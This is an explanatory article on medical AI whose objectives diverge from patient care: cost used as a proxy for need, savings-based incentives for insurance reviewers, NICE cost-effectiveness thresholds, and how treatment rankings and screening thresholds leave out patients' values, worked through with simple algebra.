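# Medical AI whose goals differ from clinicians': cost saving, patient care and patients' values

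## What medical AI is asked to optimise, and who decides

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that finds patterns in data and uses them to help predict who is likely to fall ill, choose treatments and decide what an insurer will pay for. People set the goal of every such system. A developer chooses what it predicts, a hospital or insurer buys it for a purpose, and with the newest systems anyone who writes the instructions can change the goal from one question to the next. That goal can differ from a clinician's duty to the patient. The system may serve an institution's finances at the expense of care, or give medically sound advice that takes no account of the patient's values, including moral, religious and cultural commitments.

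### Kinds of system

Risk predictors use a patient's record to estimate the chance of a later event, such as a sudden decline on the ward or a year of high medical costs. Hospitals also use the same methods for administrative work. The federal health-technology office, ASTP (2025), reports that US hospitals' use of predictive AI to simplify billing rose by 25 percentage points between 2023 and 2024. Predicting inpatients' outcomes was still the most common use, and ASTP found that 71% of hospitals had some predictive AI integrated with their electronic records.

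Utilisation-review tools serve the payer, the insurer or public programme that pays for care. In utilisation review, the payer checks whether care is necessary and covered, before, during or after treatment. When the payer must approve treatment before it starts, the check is called prior authorization. This is routine in Medicare Advantage, the privately run branch of Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people. Medicare Advantage insurers received nearly 53 million requests in 2024, or 1.7 per member, according to the health-policy organisation KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). In traditional Medicare, which the government runs, the figure was about 2 per 100 people.

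It is harder to establish how much of this work AI does. The best figures come from a survey of 93 health insurers for 16 state regulators, which Humphreys (2025) summarises in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*. Of the 76 companies that sold individual cover, 52 used or were exploring AI for approving requests and only 9 for denying them. However, the insurers were reporting their own practices, and a tool that approves the easy requests also determines which ones go to a human reviewer.

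Treatment recommenders propose a drug, dose, test or course of action for a particular patient. Hospitals have been slow to adopt them. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) attributes this to clinicians' doubts about accuracy and reliability.

General language models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 and its successors, produce text in response to any written request. They were not built for a single clinical task, but with the right instructions they can do some of the work of all the other kinds of medical AI. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* describes a survey in which 31.5% of hospitals already had generative AI in their records system and another 24.7% planned to add it within a year. Patients also consult these models directly.

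### Objectives, labels and proxies

An objective is the quantity that people build, train, pay or instruct a system to make as large or as small as possible. For a risk predictor, it is usually a measure of prediction error. Developers collect past records and choose one recorded outcome for the model to predict for each patient, such as death within thirty days, a diagnosis of sepsis, or dollars spent in the following year. This outcome is called the label. Training then adjusts the model to bring its predictions as close to the labels as possible, averaged over all the patients. Typically, this means finding the *f* with the smallest average value of (*f*(*x*) − *y*)², where *x* is the record, *y* the label and *f*(*x*) the prediction. The procedure includes no check on whether *y* is a good record of what matters.

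The label *y* that a model learns to predict is often a stand-in. In *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) distinguish the target, what a system claims to predict, from the proxy, a measurable variable used because the target is hard to observe. Cost can be a proxy for need, and a documented diagnosis for disease. They add that labels reflect the testing, coding and administrative rules that produced them. Where doctors seldom test for a disease, few cases are recorded, and a model can match its labels almost perfectly while being wrong about who has the disease.

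### Where someone's priorities enter

The choice of label is only one of the points at which people's priorities enter a system. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) traces several of these points in a formula so simple that hardly anyone would call it AI. The formula estimates from a blood test how well the kidneys filter, and doctors use the result to stage kidney disease, set drug doses and decide who is eligible for a transplant. Its developers fitted it mostly to data from Black and White participants, and chose to make its estimates match a slower, direct measurement of filtration as closely as possible. Other people chose the cut-offs at which a result would change a patient's care.

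Until 2021, guidelines also recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black. Developers had added the adjustment because it brought the estimates closer to the direct measurement. Major hospitals began to object in 2020, partly because it could delay Black patients' eligibility for a transplant, and a national task force later recommended a new equation without race. The regression could not determine how much accuracy to give up for fairer access.

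Choosing an alarm threshold, or cut-off, involves a value judgement, though it is easy to mistake for a technical setting. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 12% chance of sepsis. A nurse will come if the hospital sets the threshold at 10%, but not if it sets it at 20%. For a given model, the lower threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, so choosing between them means deciding how many unnecessary visits are acceptable to avoid missing one infection.

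Language models add further points where people's values can enter. Developers choose a huge body of text and train the model to predict the next word in it. Hired workers then write sample answers for the model to imitate, and raters rank its outputs. The developers use the rankings to train a second model that scores answers, and use the scores to push the first model towards answers that raters like. Yu and colleagues note that about 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers for InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chatbots. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), Isaac Kohane, an informatics professor at Harvard Medical School, thinks this stage matters more ethically than the biased data that critics usually discuss.

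After training, a hospital, an insurer or a patient gives the model a written instruction, called a prompt. In Kohane's example, GPT-4 recommended growth hormone for a short boy when prompted to answer as a specialist and argued against it when prompted to answer as an insurer.

The contract is easy to overlook because it leaves no trace in the software. Some makers of medical technology charge a monthly subscription and others charge a fee for each use, according to *Improving payment incentives in Medicare* (2026), a report by MedPAC, the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicare. A vendor that charges per use earns more when clinicians run the tool more often, and a reviewing company that keeps a share of the spending it prevents earns more when it refuses more. Contracts can also determine what clinicians use. In the survey that Humphreys summarised, 19 insurers selling individual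 cover intended to require doctors and hospitals in their networks to use software containing AI.

### What each party wants and owes

Patients want to get better, but they also want things like time at home, a treatment they can bear, and a death in keeping with their faith. Decision analysts express these preferences as utility, a number for how good or bad an outcome is to a particular person. Patients seldom take part in the choices just described, except when they type the prompt themselves.

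A clinician's duty is to the individual patient. Clinicians also have their own interests, including income and getting home on time, but society lets them make value judgments about other people's lives because medical ethics binds them. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* that there is no comparable reason to trust an algorithm doing the same job.

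A hospital owes its patients adequate care but also has to stay solvent. According to Harvard Magazine, even Mass General Brigham, a large academic system in Boston, runs at a loss, and hospitals in this position may favour AI that improves billing or expands their best-paid specialties.

A payer owes its members the necessary care that their policy covers. Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage judgments of medical necessity to be "based on the circumstances of each specific individual", according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). The payer also holds money that belongs to everyone in the plan, so it has a legitimate reason to refuse low-value care, meaning treatment with little or no expected benefit to the patient relative to its harms and cost. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide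 New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) describes refusing such care as the purpose of prior authorization, and delaying or denying necessary care as its risk.

The vendor has a contract with the buyer and, as a rule, none with the patient.

### How payment shapes an institution's goal

Under fee-for-service, the payer pays a hospital or doctor separately for each service. The usual rate covers the average cost of a service, including a share of the building and the machines. An extra scan, however, costs the hospital only the staff time and supplies it uses up. Suppose the rate for a scan is $400 and those extra costs are $100. Each additional scan then brings in $300, whether or not the patient needed it. Now take an insurer that receives a fixed $1,000 a month for the same patient. The same scan leaves it $400 poorer. (The figures are invented; the reasoning is MedPAC's.)

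People do respond to payment incentives. The review *Looking inside the lab* describes an experiment by Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues in which participants playing doctors overtreated patients in good or middling health when paid a fee for each service, and undertreated moderately and severely ill patients when paid a fixed sum per patient. A laboratory game leaves out reputation, law and the sight of a real patient, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

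The pattern is less simple in real insurance. By 2025 Medicare Advantage covered 55% of people with full Medicare benefits, and MedPAC estimates that its plans spend 15 to 18 percent less on medical services than traditional Medicare would have spent on the same people. Yet in surveys, people in Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare report broadly similar access to care and satisfaction. Regulation, quality ratings and the risk of losing dissatisfied members all restrain the plans. Many plans also pay their doctors per service, so a doctor may gain from a scan that the plan would rather not pay for.

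An insurer's saving does not always reach the public either, so "cost saving" here has to mean saving for a particular party. Medicare pays a plan more for members with more recorded diagnoses, which gives the plan a reason to look for diagnoses as well as to limit treatment. In the regulators' survey, 43 insurers used AI to inform their methods for this kind of adjustment. MedPAC projects that in 2026 Medicare will spend 14 percent more on Medicare Advantage members, about $76 billion, than it would if they were in the traditional programme. It attributes most of the excess to heavier coding of diagnoses and to plans attracting people who cost less than predicted from their records.

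### When the best treatment depends on the patient

Even when cost is not an issue, many medical decisions are preference-sensitive, meaning that there is more than one medically reasonable option and the best one depends on what the patient values. A familiar example is whether to continue aggressive treatment for an advanced cancer or switch to palliative care. The recommended approach to such decisions is shared decision-making, in which the clinician explains the evidence, the patient explains their values, and they choose together.

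The usual framework of medical ethics has four principles. As Chandak and colleagues define them, autonomy means letting the patient's own wishes count, beneficence means doing what is best for the patient, nonmaleficence means not causing foreseeable harm, and justice means fairly balancing the good of one person and the good of the public. The principles are deliberately unranked, and they often conflict. For instance, when a psychiatrist considers holding a patient in hospital against their will to prevent a suicide, reasonable clinicians disagree about what to do. A system that recommends one course therefore gives some principles more weight than others, whether or not anyone chose the weights.

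*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) distinguishes allocative values, which concern the distribution of resources and an organisation's business model, from individual-care values, which concern one patient's preferences, tolerance of risk and view of a life worth living. The distinction helps to separate the financial question from the question of a patient's values, since a system can be at fault on either one alone.

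### Three failures that are easy to confuse

Developers sometimes have the right goal but choose a poor proxy for it. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* recounts the standard example, a commercial score meant to find patients who need extra care. The score predicted patients' future spending instead of their need, so it passed over Black patients who were as sick as the white patients it selected. A better label can fix this kind of mistake, and developers acting in good faith will want to know about it.

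When an institution has chosen a system's goal on purpose, better data or a more capable model will only make the system pursue that goal more effectively. Remedies have to change payment arrangements, contracts or the law. Aiming to save money is not wrong in itself, since refusing a useless operation spares the patient its risks and everyone else its cost, but it becomes a failure when patients lose care they were owed.

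A recommendation can also leave out the patient's values even when every label is accurate and nobody profits. A system might correctly identify the treatment with the longest expected survival and recommend it to a woman who would rather live fewer months but spend them at home and clear-headed. The system lacks information about her preferences, which only she or someone who knows her well can supply. More survival data would not help her, nor would a change in how the hospital is paid.

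A faulty proxy that began as a mistake can become a deliberate choice if the owner learns of the fault and keeps the proxy because it is profitable. The output alone rarely shows which failure produced it. For example, a tool might advise ending a patient's stay in a rehabilitation unit after two weeks. The label it was trained on may have recorded how long insurers paid for earlier patients' stays, rather than how long those patients needed. Its owner may have set out to shorten stays. Or the tool may have weighed recovery correctly for the average patient but given no weight to this patient's determination to climb her own stairs. The advice would be the same in each case, so finding the cause means examining the label, the contract and what anyone asked the patient.

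## Theory: how a cost objective departs from patient care, and when it does not

A cost objective can lead a system away from patient care through the label it learns from or through its owner's payment contract. Simple algebra describes both routes and helps show when saving money does not harm patients.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

Many US health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and more appointments. Places are limited, so the health systems use a model to help choose who gets one, and the model often predicts next year's spending. What a patient's care costs depends on how ill they are, but also on how much of the care they need actually reaches them. Roughly,

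recorded cost ≈ need × access,

where access is the share of needed care that the patient receives. (Prices also vary, but assume here that they are the same for everyone.)

When a programme selects patients by predicted cost, people who get less of the care they need must be sicker to qualify. Suppose Anna and Ruth are equally ill, each with a need of 10. Anna lives near a clinic and gets all the care she needs, so her recorded cost is 10. Ruth works shifts, has no car and gets 70% of the care she needs, so her recorded cost is 7. If the programme admits everyone whose predicted cost is above 8, it admits Anna but not Ruth. Ruth's need would have to exceed 8 ÷ 0.7, or about 11.4, for her to qualify, compared with 8 for Anna.

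Insurance alone does not make access to care equal. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues list other obstacles, including distance, transport, inflexible jobs, child care, discrimination and distrust of doctors. They studied the commercial score described earlier, and the section on audits gives their measurements.

A more accurate cost model would not help Ruth. Her recorded cost is 7, so even a perfect model would predict 7, and she would still be turned away. In a slide presentation, Mullainathan (2021) equated accurate prediction of utilisation with biased prediction of health.

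Predicting cost more accurately can even make a model worse at predicting need. Suppose an early version of the model uses only diagnoses, which are the same for both women. It predicts the average of their costs, 8.5, for each, so both get a place. The developers then add postcode and past spending. The model now predicts 10 for Anna and 7 for Ruth, and Ruth loses her place. The average squared error against cost has fallen from 2.25 to zero, but the error against need has doubled from 2.25 to 4.5.

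*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* proves that giving a model more information can make it better at predicting a proxy, *Y*′, but worse at predicting the outcome that matters, *Y*. If a model already uses information *X* to predict *Y*′, adding information *Z* makes it worse at predicting *Y* when, among patients with the same *X*, the predictions made with *Z* are on average unrelated to *Y* or tend to fall as *Y* rises. The paper also compares two models trained to predict cost, using synthetic data built to resemble the hospital records that Obermeyer and colleagues had used. The model that used only current health found more high-need patients than the one that also used past spending and demographic details, at every programme size tested.

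The same paper shows that adding more data, the usual advice, would generally improve predictions of need as well as cost if the two differed only by random noise. But access to care tends to follow income, race and neighbourhood, and health records contain plenty of information about all three.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this kind of bias is harder to detect than other kinds. Ruth's predicted 7 matches her recorded 7, so someone would notice the problem only by measuring need separately.

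Lee, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the effect in India in *Correcting historical bias in machine learning predictions of healthcare utilization in India*, using a survey of 55,698 people aged 45 and over. They trained one model on everybody and another on the 51,277 people with no recorded unmet need for care. The second model predicted 8.9% more outpatient visits overall. For hospital admissions, the difference was 28% among poorer people and 1% among richer people. This fits the need-times-access model, although people with unmet need may differ in other ways too, so the gap may not measure missing care accurately. Leaving them out does not make access equal either. Among people with no recorded unmet need, the poorest fifth still averaged 2.0 outpatient visits a year and the richest fifth 3.1, a difference that better health among the poor is unlikely to explain.

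Predicting cost still makes some sense because insurance claims record spending well, sicker patients do cost more on average, and the programmes exist partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues call the choice reasonable and note that the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. They also point out that health systems want to find the patients who would benefit most from extra help, and assume that these are the patients with the greatest need. But someone may be very ill with a condition that extra nursing will not improve. A count of illnesses would therefore be a better label than cost, but still an imperfect measure of who would benefit.

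Labels unrelated to money can also reflect the care people received. Char, Shah and Magnus (2018), in *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care*, give the example of extremely premature babies. If clinicians always withdraw care from them, a model trained on the records may treat extreme prematurity as always fatal, and its predictions would then appear to justify withdrawing care.

### When people respond to the measure

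Nobody in Anna and Ruth's story changed their behaviour because of the cut-off, but in practice people often do. Goodhart's law is that a measure becomes a worse guide once people treat it as a target.

Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2025), in *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes*, review two financial incentives for doctors. An English scheme penalised general practitioners when too few of their patients with high blood pressure had it under control. Doctors prescribed more blood-pressure drugs, as intended. They also retested patients whose first reading was too high, had more patients exempted, and reported more readings exactly at the limit, which suggests they rounded down. In New Jersey, some hospitals joined a programme that paid doctors for lowering the cost of care. Doctors sent the patients who were cheapest to treat to those hospitals and received the payments. Overall costs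 did not fall, and patients travelled further.

People can respond to a model that predicts cost in the same ways. If a place in a care programme depends on recorded diagnoses and spending, a clinic that bills thoroughly will get more of its patients in than a clinic that treats the same illnesses but records less. An insurer can also meet a cost target by avoiding expensive people, and *Machine learning in health financing* lists the exclusion of high-cost patients among the dangers of these methods. A proxy that worked tolerably well in testing can therefore get worse once a hospital uses it. Ruth's problem was different, because cost understated her need before anyone made it a target.

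Developers could also build in the distortion on purpose. Char and colleagues warned in 2018 that companies might program clinical software to raise profits for its makers or buyers without the knowledge of the clinicians who use it. The software could recommend drugs, tests or devices in which the company has a stake, or change where doctors refer their patients. It could also steer doctors towards actions that improve a hospital's quality scores without improving care. Char and colleagues cited two precedents from outside medicine, Uber's tool for spotting undercover officials and the Volkswagen software that cut emissions only during tests. They gave no clinical case. They argued that companies may be tempted to do the same in medicine because the people who build and buy these systems seldom treat the patients.

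### Paying a reviewer from the savings

A contract can create the temptation without any secret code. Suppose a payer hires a company to review requests for treatment and gives it a share of the spending that its refusals prevent, an arrangement called share-of-savings pay. Let *p* be the price of the treatment, *s* the company's share, and *r* the chance that someone appeals the denial and wins, in which case the company gets nothing. On average, a denial earns the company

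*s* · *p* · (1 − *r*).

With invented figures of *p* = $5,000, *s* = 0.15 and *r* = 0.1, the formula gives 0.15 × $5,000 × 0.9, or $675. An approval earns nothing. The formula does not include the patient's need for the treatment.

A patient's need could affect the calculation through *r*, because patients denied important care may appeal and win more often. Suppose half of all denials of needed care are overturned on appeal. Such a denial still earns the company $375 on average. Appeals reduce the reward for a wrongful denial, but the company still does better by refusing unless every such denial is overturned.

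In The Conversation's *Medicare is Experimenting With Having AI Review Claims* (2026), health economists make the same point about a Medicare pilot that pays reviewing companies this way. They also see an advantage in the arrangement, because Medicare can observe the fixed percentage of the savings that the companies receive, so the payments can never exceed the savings.

An insurer that receives a fixed sum per member keeps the whole saving, so *s* is in effect 1 and the same denial is worth $4,500 to it. The reviewer, which receives only 15%, has a much weaker incentive. However, the insurer may have to pay later if an untreated patient gets worse, and it may lose a dissatisfied member. The reviewer bears neither loss because its only stake is its share of the immediate saving.

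AI matters here partly because it makes reviewing requests cheap. On the same terms, refusing a $400 scan would earn the company $54, so it would not pay a nurse $100 to look for grounds to refuse. If software can do that for $1, refusing small requests becomes profitable too. Cheap review could also help patients by speeding up approvals. According to The Conversation, the little research available suggests that insurers deny more requests and cut care further when they use AI in prior authorization.

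A penalty for wrongful denials changes the calculation because it depends on need. Suppose that auditors catch a fraction *d* of wrongful denials and charge the company *F* for each one. Refusing needed care now earns

*s* · *p* · (1 − *r*) − *d* · *F*,

while refusing unneeded care still earns the full $675. If auditors catch one wrongful denial in five, the penalty must exceed $3,375 before the company loses money by refusing care that it knows the patient needs. If they catch one in twenty, it must exceed $13,500. A fine that looks severe on paper may do little when audits are rare.

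Companies are often unsure whether care is necessary. Let *q* be the company's estimate of the chance that it is. The company gains by refusing whenever *q* · *d* · *F* is less than $675. If one in five wrongful refusals is caught and the fine is $6,750, it gains by refusing any request with less than an even chance of being necessary. Doubling the fine lowers that threshold to one in four. By setting the fine, the payer in effect chooses how much unnecessary treatment to accept to avoid one wrongful refusal, as a hospital does when it sets an alarm threshold. A very large fine would lead the company to approve nearly everything, including treatment that harms people.

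Paying vendors a percentage can also increase spending. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) describes contracts that give a vendor a percentage of the extra revenue from its medical coding software. If *p* is now the extra payment for recording a more serious diagnosis, the vendor receives a share of *p* each time that diagnosis is recorded and paid for, whether or not the patient has the disease.

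### The case for counting cost

It can still be right to count cost. When a health service with a fixed budget spends money on a treatment with little benefit, it can't spend that money on another patient who would have gained more. That patient is usually unknown and has no part in the decision. Counting cost gives their interests some weight, as they should have under the principle of justice.

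Britain does this openly through the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which medicines are worth their price. NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine the length of life a treatment adds with its effect on quality of life. One extra year in full health counts as one QALY, as do two extra years at half quality. Since April 2026 the standard threshold has been £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained, up from £20,000 to £30,000.

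Suppose a new drug costs £60,000 more than the current treatment and gives patients two more years at 75% quality, or 1.5 QALYs. It costs £40,000 per QALY, which is above the range. If the manufacturer cut the extra cost to £45,000, the figure would be £30,000 and the drug would fall within it. The same rule can be written as

net value = *λ* × (QALYs gained) − (extra cost),

where *λ* is what the service will pay for one QALY. A system that only minimises cost has in effect set *λ* to zero. It would refuse a £10 antibiotic that saves a life, because the life adds nothing to the total.

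So the objection to a pure cost objective is that, unlike NICE's rule, it has no term for health. NICE also differs in publishing its threshold, applying it to a treatment for a whole group of patients, and giving its committees no share of the money saved when they refuse a treatment. It recommends 91% of the treatments it evaluates and allows £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for some ultra-rare diseases.

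Even so, the choice of *λ* is political. NICE says it is right for the government to decide how much to spend on health. In *Prescription Drugs* (2026), a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Baroness Merron describes the higher threshold as part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States, a reason for raising it that a calculation about patients alone would not include.

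Refusing useless care also spares patients harm, even when money is not a concern. An unnecessary scan can turn up a harmless abnormality that leads to a biopsy. *Overuse of medical imaging and effects of payer-provider integration* reports that in many cases more than 30% of imaging is of low value, and that scans for knee and lower back pain are common examples.

Money can also influence clinicians' judgments of what care is necessary. When Medicare redrew its payment regions, doctors' fees rose in some places and fell in others. According to Currie and colleagues, higher fees led to more elective procedures but had no effect on deaths over four years. In other research they review, doctors who were themselves patients had about 6% fewer unscheduled caesareans than other well-educated patients, and financial incentives affected caesarean rates only among the patients who were not doctors.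 They caution that it is unclear whether the doctor-patients objected to the operation or their colleagues did not suggest it. Either way, a system that always deferred to the treating clinician would sometimes follow decisions influenced by the clinician's income. AEI's *AI’s Uncertain Cost Effects in Health Care* (2025) predicts that hospitals and doctors paid for each service are more likely to use AI to justify extra care than to eliminate it, since eliminating unnecessary care would sharply reduce their incomes.

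These arguments support giving cost some weight, but they give much less support to a reviewer who profits from each refusal, because that reviewer also has a conflict of interest, in the opposite direction.

### When saving money and caring well coincide

The goals of saving money and caring for patients align most clearly when cheaper care works equally well. Currie and colleagues cite a comparison in which doctors who received a fixed sum per patient used 12.2% fewer resources than other doctors, mostly through less physical therapy and testing, with no change in outcomes. Part of the reduction may reflect unrecorded services, since doctors who earn nothing extra for a service have less reason to record it.

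How often a refusal denies a patient necessary care depends on how common unnecessary care is and how well the system recognises it. A tool might correctly refuse 80% of unnecessary requests and wrongly refuse 20% of necessary ones. If doctors greatly overuse a procedure, 600 of every 1,000 requests might be unnecessary. The tool would refuse 480 of those, along with 80 necessary ones. If only 100 of every 1,000 requests were unnecessary, it would refuse 80 of those and 180 necessary ones. Its accuracy would be the same, but most of its refusals would be mistakes. For this reason, the economists in The Conversation urge particular caution about extending Medicare's pilot to services where unnecessary care is less common.

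The effect of a cost objective also depends on whether the party that saves money now will pay for the consequences later. Suppose a $500 treatment prevents $300 of hospital costs in each of the next five years. An insurer that expects to keep the patient for all five years gains $1,000 by paying for it. An insurer that expects the patient to leave after one year would lose $200, so it will refuse if cost is its only objective.

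Regulators can sometimes make the later costs fall on the right party. Medicare penalises hospitals when too many patients return soon after discharge. Currie and colleagues report one estimate that this reduced deaths within a year by almost 9%, because hospitals treated patients more intensively during the first stay. Jain and colleagues describe a possible contract in which a vendor detects worsening heart failure early and receives a share of these penalties that the hospital avoids. The vendor would profit by keeping patients well, but it could also profit if the hospital became reluctant to readmit patients who needed it, so the payer would still have to check how patients fared.

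Finally, the system has to be able to recommend more care as well as less. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared doctors' decisions to test for heart attack with patients' predicted risk and later health. Doctors tested many low-risk patients who gained nothing from it, and failed to test some high-risk patients who later had serious problems. General cutbacks in testing reduced useful and useless tests alike. In an early version of the paper, they estimated that 42.8% of the possible gain from better testing would come from testing people whom doctors had missed, and a tool that can only refuse tests cannot deliver any of that gain.

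## Theory: why a single best treatment leaves out the patient's values

Advice can ignore a patient's values even when money plays no part, a problem the bioethicist Rosalind McDougall examined in *Computer knows best?* (2019). Her example was Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that read a cancer patient's record and sorted the possible treatments as recommended, worth considering or not recommended.

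As McDougall describes it, Watson ranked treatments by a single goal, longer life. But the best treatment for advanced cancer often depends on the patient's preferences, so the patient should choose the goal. Watson's makers had chosen it for everyone, which neither doctor nor patient could easily see. Doctors and patients could still discuss the options after seeing the list, but McDougall thought this was too late, because the patient's values should determine the ranking. She called for "value-flexible" design, in which a program can rank the options by each patient's goals. Such a program might even improve on ordinary practice by prompting doctors and patients to talk about goals.

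Watson may not have had a goal as clear as longer life. According to *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, Watson selected treatments from consensus guidelines and refined the selection with machine learning trained by specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. If so, it roughly reproduced what those specialists would prescribe, based on whatever mix of survival, comfort and habit guided them. The patient still got a ranking based on other people's priorities, and those priorities were harder to identify than a single clear goal would have been.

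Critics often call this machine paternalism, though the term fits only loosely. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* defines paternalism as acting in a person's best interests against their expressed preference. Watson had no information about the patient's preference, so it could not override it, and was more like a doctor who forgets to ask what the patient wants.

### Is a ranking only advice?

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied to McDougall in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* Among other objections, he thinks that calling Watson AI, when it used machine learning, makes it sound more threatening than it is. McDougall's argument does not depend on the label, because a printed flow chart that ranked treatments by survival would also leave out the patient's values.

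Di Nucci also thinks McDougall underestimates machine learning. He argues that it can handle far more detail about a patient than an overworked oncologist can, so it should be well placed to consider individual wishes. But he agrees that Watson ought to consider them, which is most of what she asked for, and McDougall (2019) replied in *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* that she had described opportunities as well as risks. More data may also help less than he expects. Records of thousands of tumours can show which drug is likely to shrink a patient's tumour, but not whether the patient would accept numb fingers for four more months of life. Someone has to ask the patient, or guess from what similar people have wanted. The system then has to use the answer, but *The Value Sensitivity Gap* found that language models acknowledged patients' stated values every time while changing their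 recommendations only modestly.

A more serious objection is that Watson only gives advice. The doctor and patient make the decision, and Di Nucci thinks the patient's values belong in that decision, not in the evidence. He adds that if ranked options put pressure on patients, doctors were pressuring them this way long before software did. Some doctors did use Watson the way he describes. *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients* states that after Watson makes its recommendations, doctors must choose a plan that suits the patient's physical and mental state, finances and willingness to accept treatment.

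A ranking of treatments is advice, not a decision, but it contains a value judgment as well as evidence. The evidence might be a table of expected survival, nausea and weeks in hospital for each treatment. To rank the treatments, someone has to decide how much nausea a month of life is worth, and no clinical trial can settle that. *Owning Decisions* points out that a system can have all the facts right and still evaluate them differently from its user. The ranking is also likely to influence people. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, warn of automation bias, the tendency to give computer-generated recommendations too much weight.

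Di Nucci worries that if a program included the patient's wishes in its calculations, as McDougall proposes, its advice might become opaque and no longer purely medical. A survival ranking isn't purely medical either, but he is right about the opacity. When a program ranks hospice care first, the doctor needs to know whether the other treatments are unlikely to work or whether the ranking reflects an assumption that this patient hates hospitals. To avoid this problem, a program would have to show the medical facts and the patient's values separately.

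### Separating probability from utility

Decision analysis, which doctors and mathematicians began to apply to medicine in the 1950s, keeps them apart. The analyst lists the options and every outcome that each could lead to. The probability of an outcome comes from medical evidence, and its utility comes from the patient. The expected utility of an option is then

*p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … ,

where each *p* is the probability of an outcome and each *u* is its utility. The best option is the one with the highest total. A doctor who disagrees with the result can check whether the quarrel is over a probability or a utility.

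Take a patient with two options. Treatment A would give her 3 years of life at quality *u*, on a scale where 1 is full health and 0 is no better than being dead. A has heavy side effects, and how much they matter depends on her. Treatment B would give her 1.5 years at a quality of 0.9. In quality-adjusted years A is worth 3*u* and B is worth 1.5 × 0.9, or 1.35, so A is better only if

3*u* > 1.35, that is, *u* > 0.45.

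A woman who could still do most of what she enjoys while on A might put *u* at 0.8, which makes A worth 2.4. A pianist who would lose the feeling in her fingers might put *u* at 0.3, which makes A worth 0.9 and B the better treatment for her. Ranking the treatments by survival puts A first for both women.

How often such a ranking is wrong depends on the gap in survival. Here it is wrong only for patients who would rate life on A (*u*) below 0.45, and there may not be many of them. If A gave 1.6 years instead of 3, it would still rank first because patients would live about five weeks longer than on B, but B would be better for everyone with *u* below 0.84, which is many more people.

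Using an average utility would not solve the problem. If half of patients put *u* at 0.8 and half at 0.4, the average is 0.6, and a program that used it would recommend A to everyone, including the half who would do better with B. Averages are still common because measuring utilities one patient at a time is slow. Yu and colleagues explain that researchers usually send questionnaires to a sample of the population instead, and that applying the results to individuals raises a problem of autonomy. Averages suit a body like NICE, which decides for a whole group, better than they suit a doctor advising one person.

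The example also assumes that three years are worth twice as much as a year and a half, which may not be true. The three years might be an average of a 60% chance of living five years and a 40% chance of dying during treatment. A patient whose daughter is getting married next summer may care most about being at the wedding. If B reliably gives her a year and a half, she will live to attend, but with A she has only a 60% chance. Decision analysis can account for this by giving a high utility to every outcome in which she lives until the summer. But someone has to ask about the wedding first, because the analysis covers only the outcomes people include in it.

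### The trade-off inside a threshold

*AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* argues that using AI only for medical facts, such as whether a scan shows cancer, and leaving the choice of treatment to people would probably not solve the problem. For example, screening software that estimates a probability of cancer and then reports "recall" or "no recall" has compared that probability with a threshold. As with the sepsis alarm, the threshold contains a value judgement, and we can work out that judgement with simple algebra.

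Let *p* be the probability that the patient has cancer, *m* the harm of missing it and *h* the harm of an unnecessary biopsy. On average, recalling her does more good than harm when

*p* · *m* > (1 − *p*) · *h*, that is, *p* > *h* ÷ (*h* + *m*).

If a patient thinks a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a biopsy is worthwhile for her when the chance of cancer is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. That threshold is 5% if she thinks a missed cancer is nineteen times as bad, and 20% if she thinks it is four times as bad.

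A program with a fixed threshold of 10% therefore treats every patient as if her ratio were nine to one. When it estimates a 7% chance of cancer, it reports "no recall". This suits a woman who dreads surgery and has already had two needless biopsies. It is the wrong answer, though not a medical error, for a woman whose mother died of a cancer found late and who would put the ratio at nineteen to one.

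The ethicist Kathleen Creel and her co-authors have argued that medical AI should put the patient's values first when it weighs these risks, according to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. A program could do this by showing the probability and letting the doctor and patient choose the threshold. Or it could set the threshold from the patient's answers to a questionnaire, much as financial advisers ask clients how much risk they can bear. Either would take more of the clinic's time than a fixed threshold does. Some patients will also have no view, or will not know enough about overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused trouble) to form one. The program then needs a default threshold, which someone else has to choose for them.

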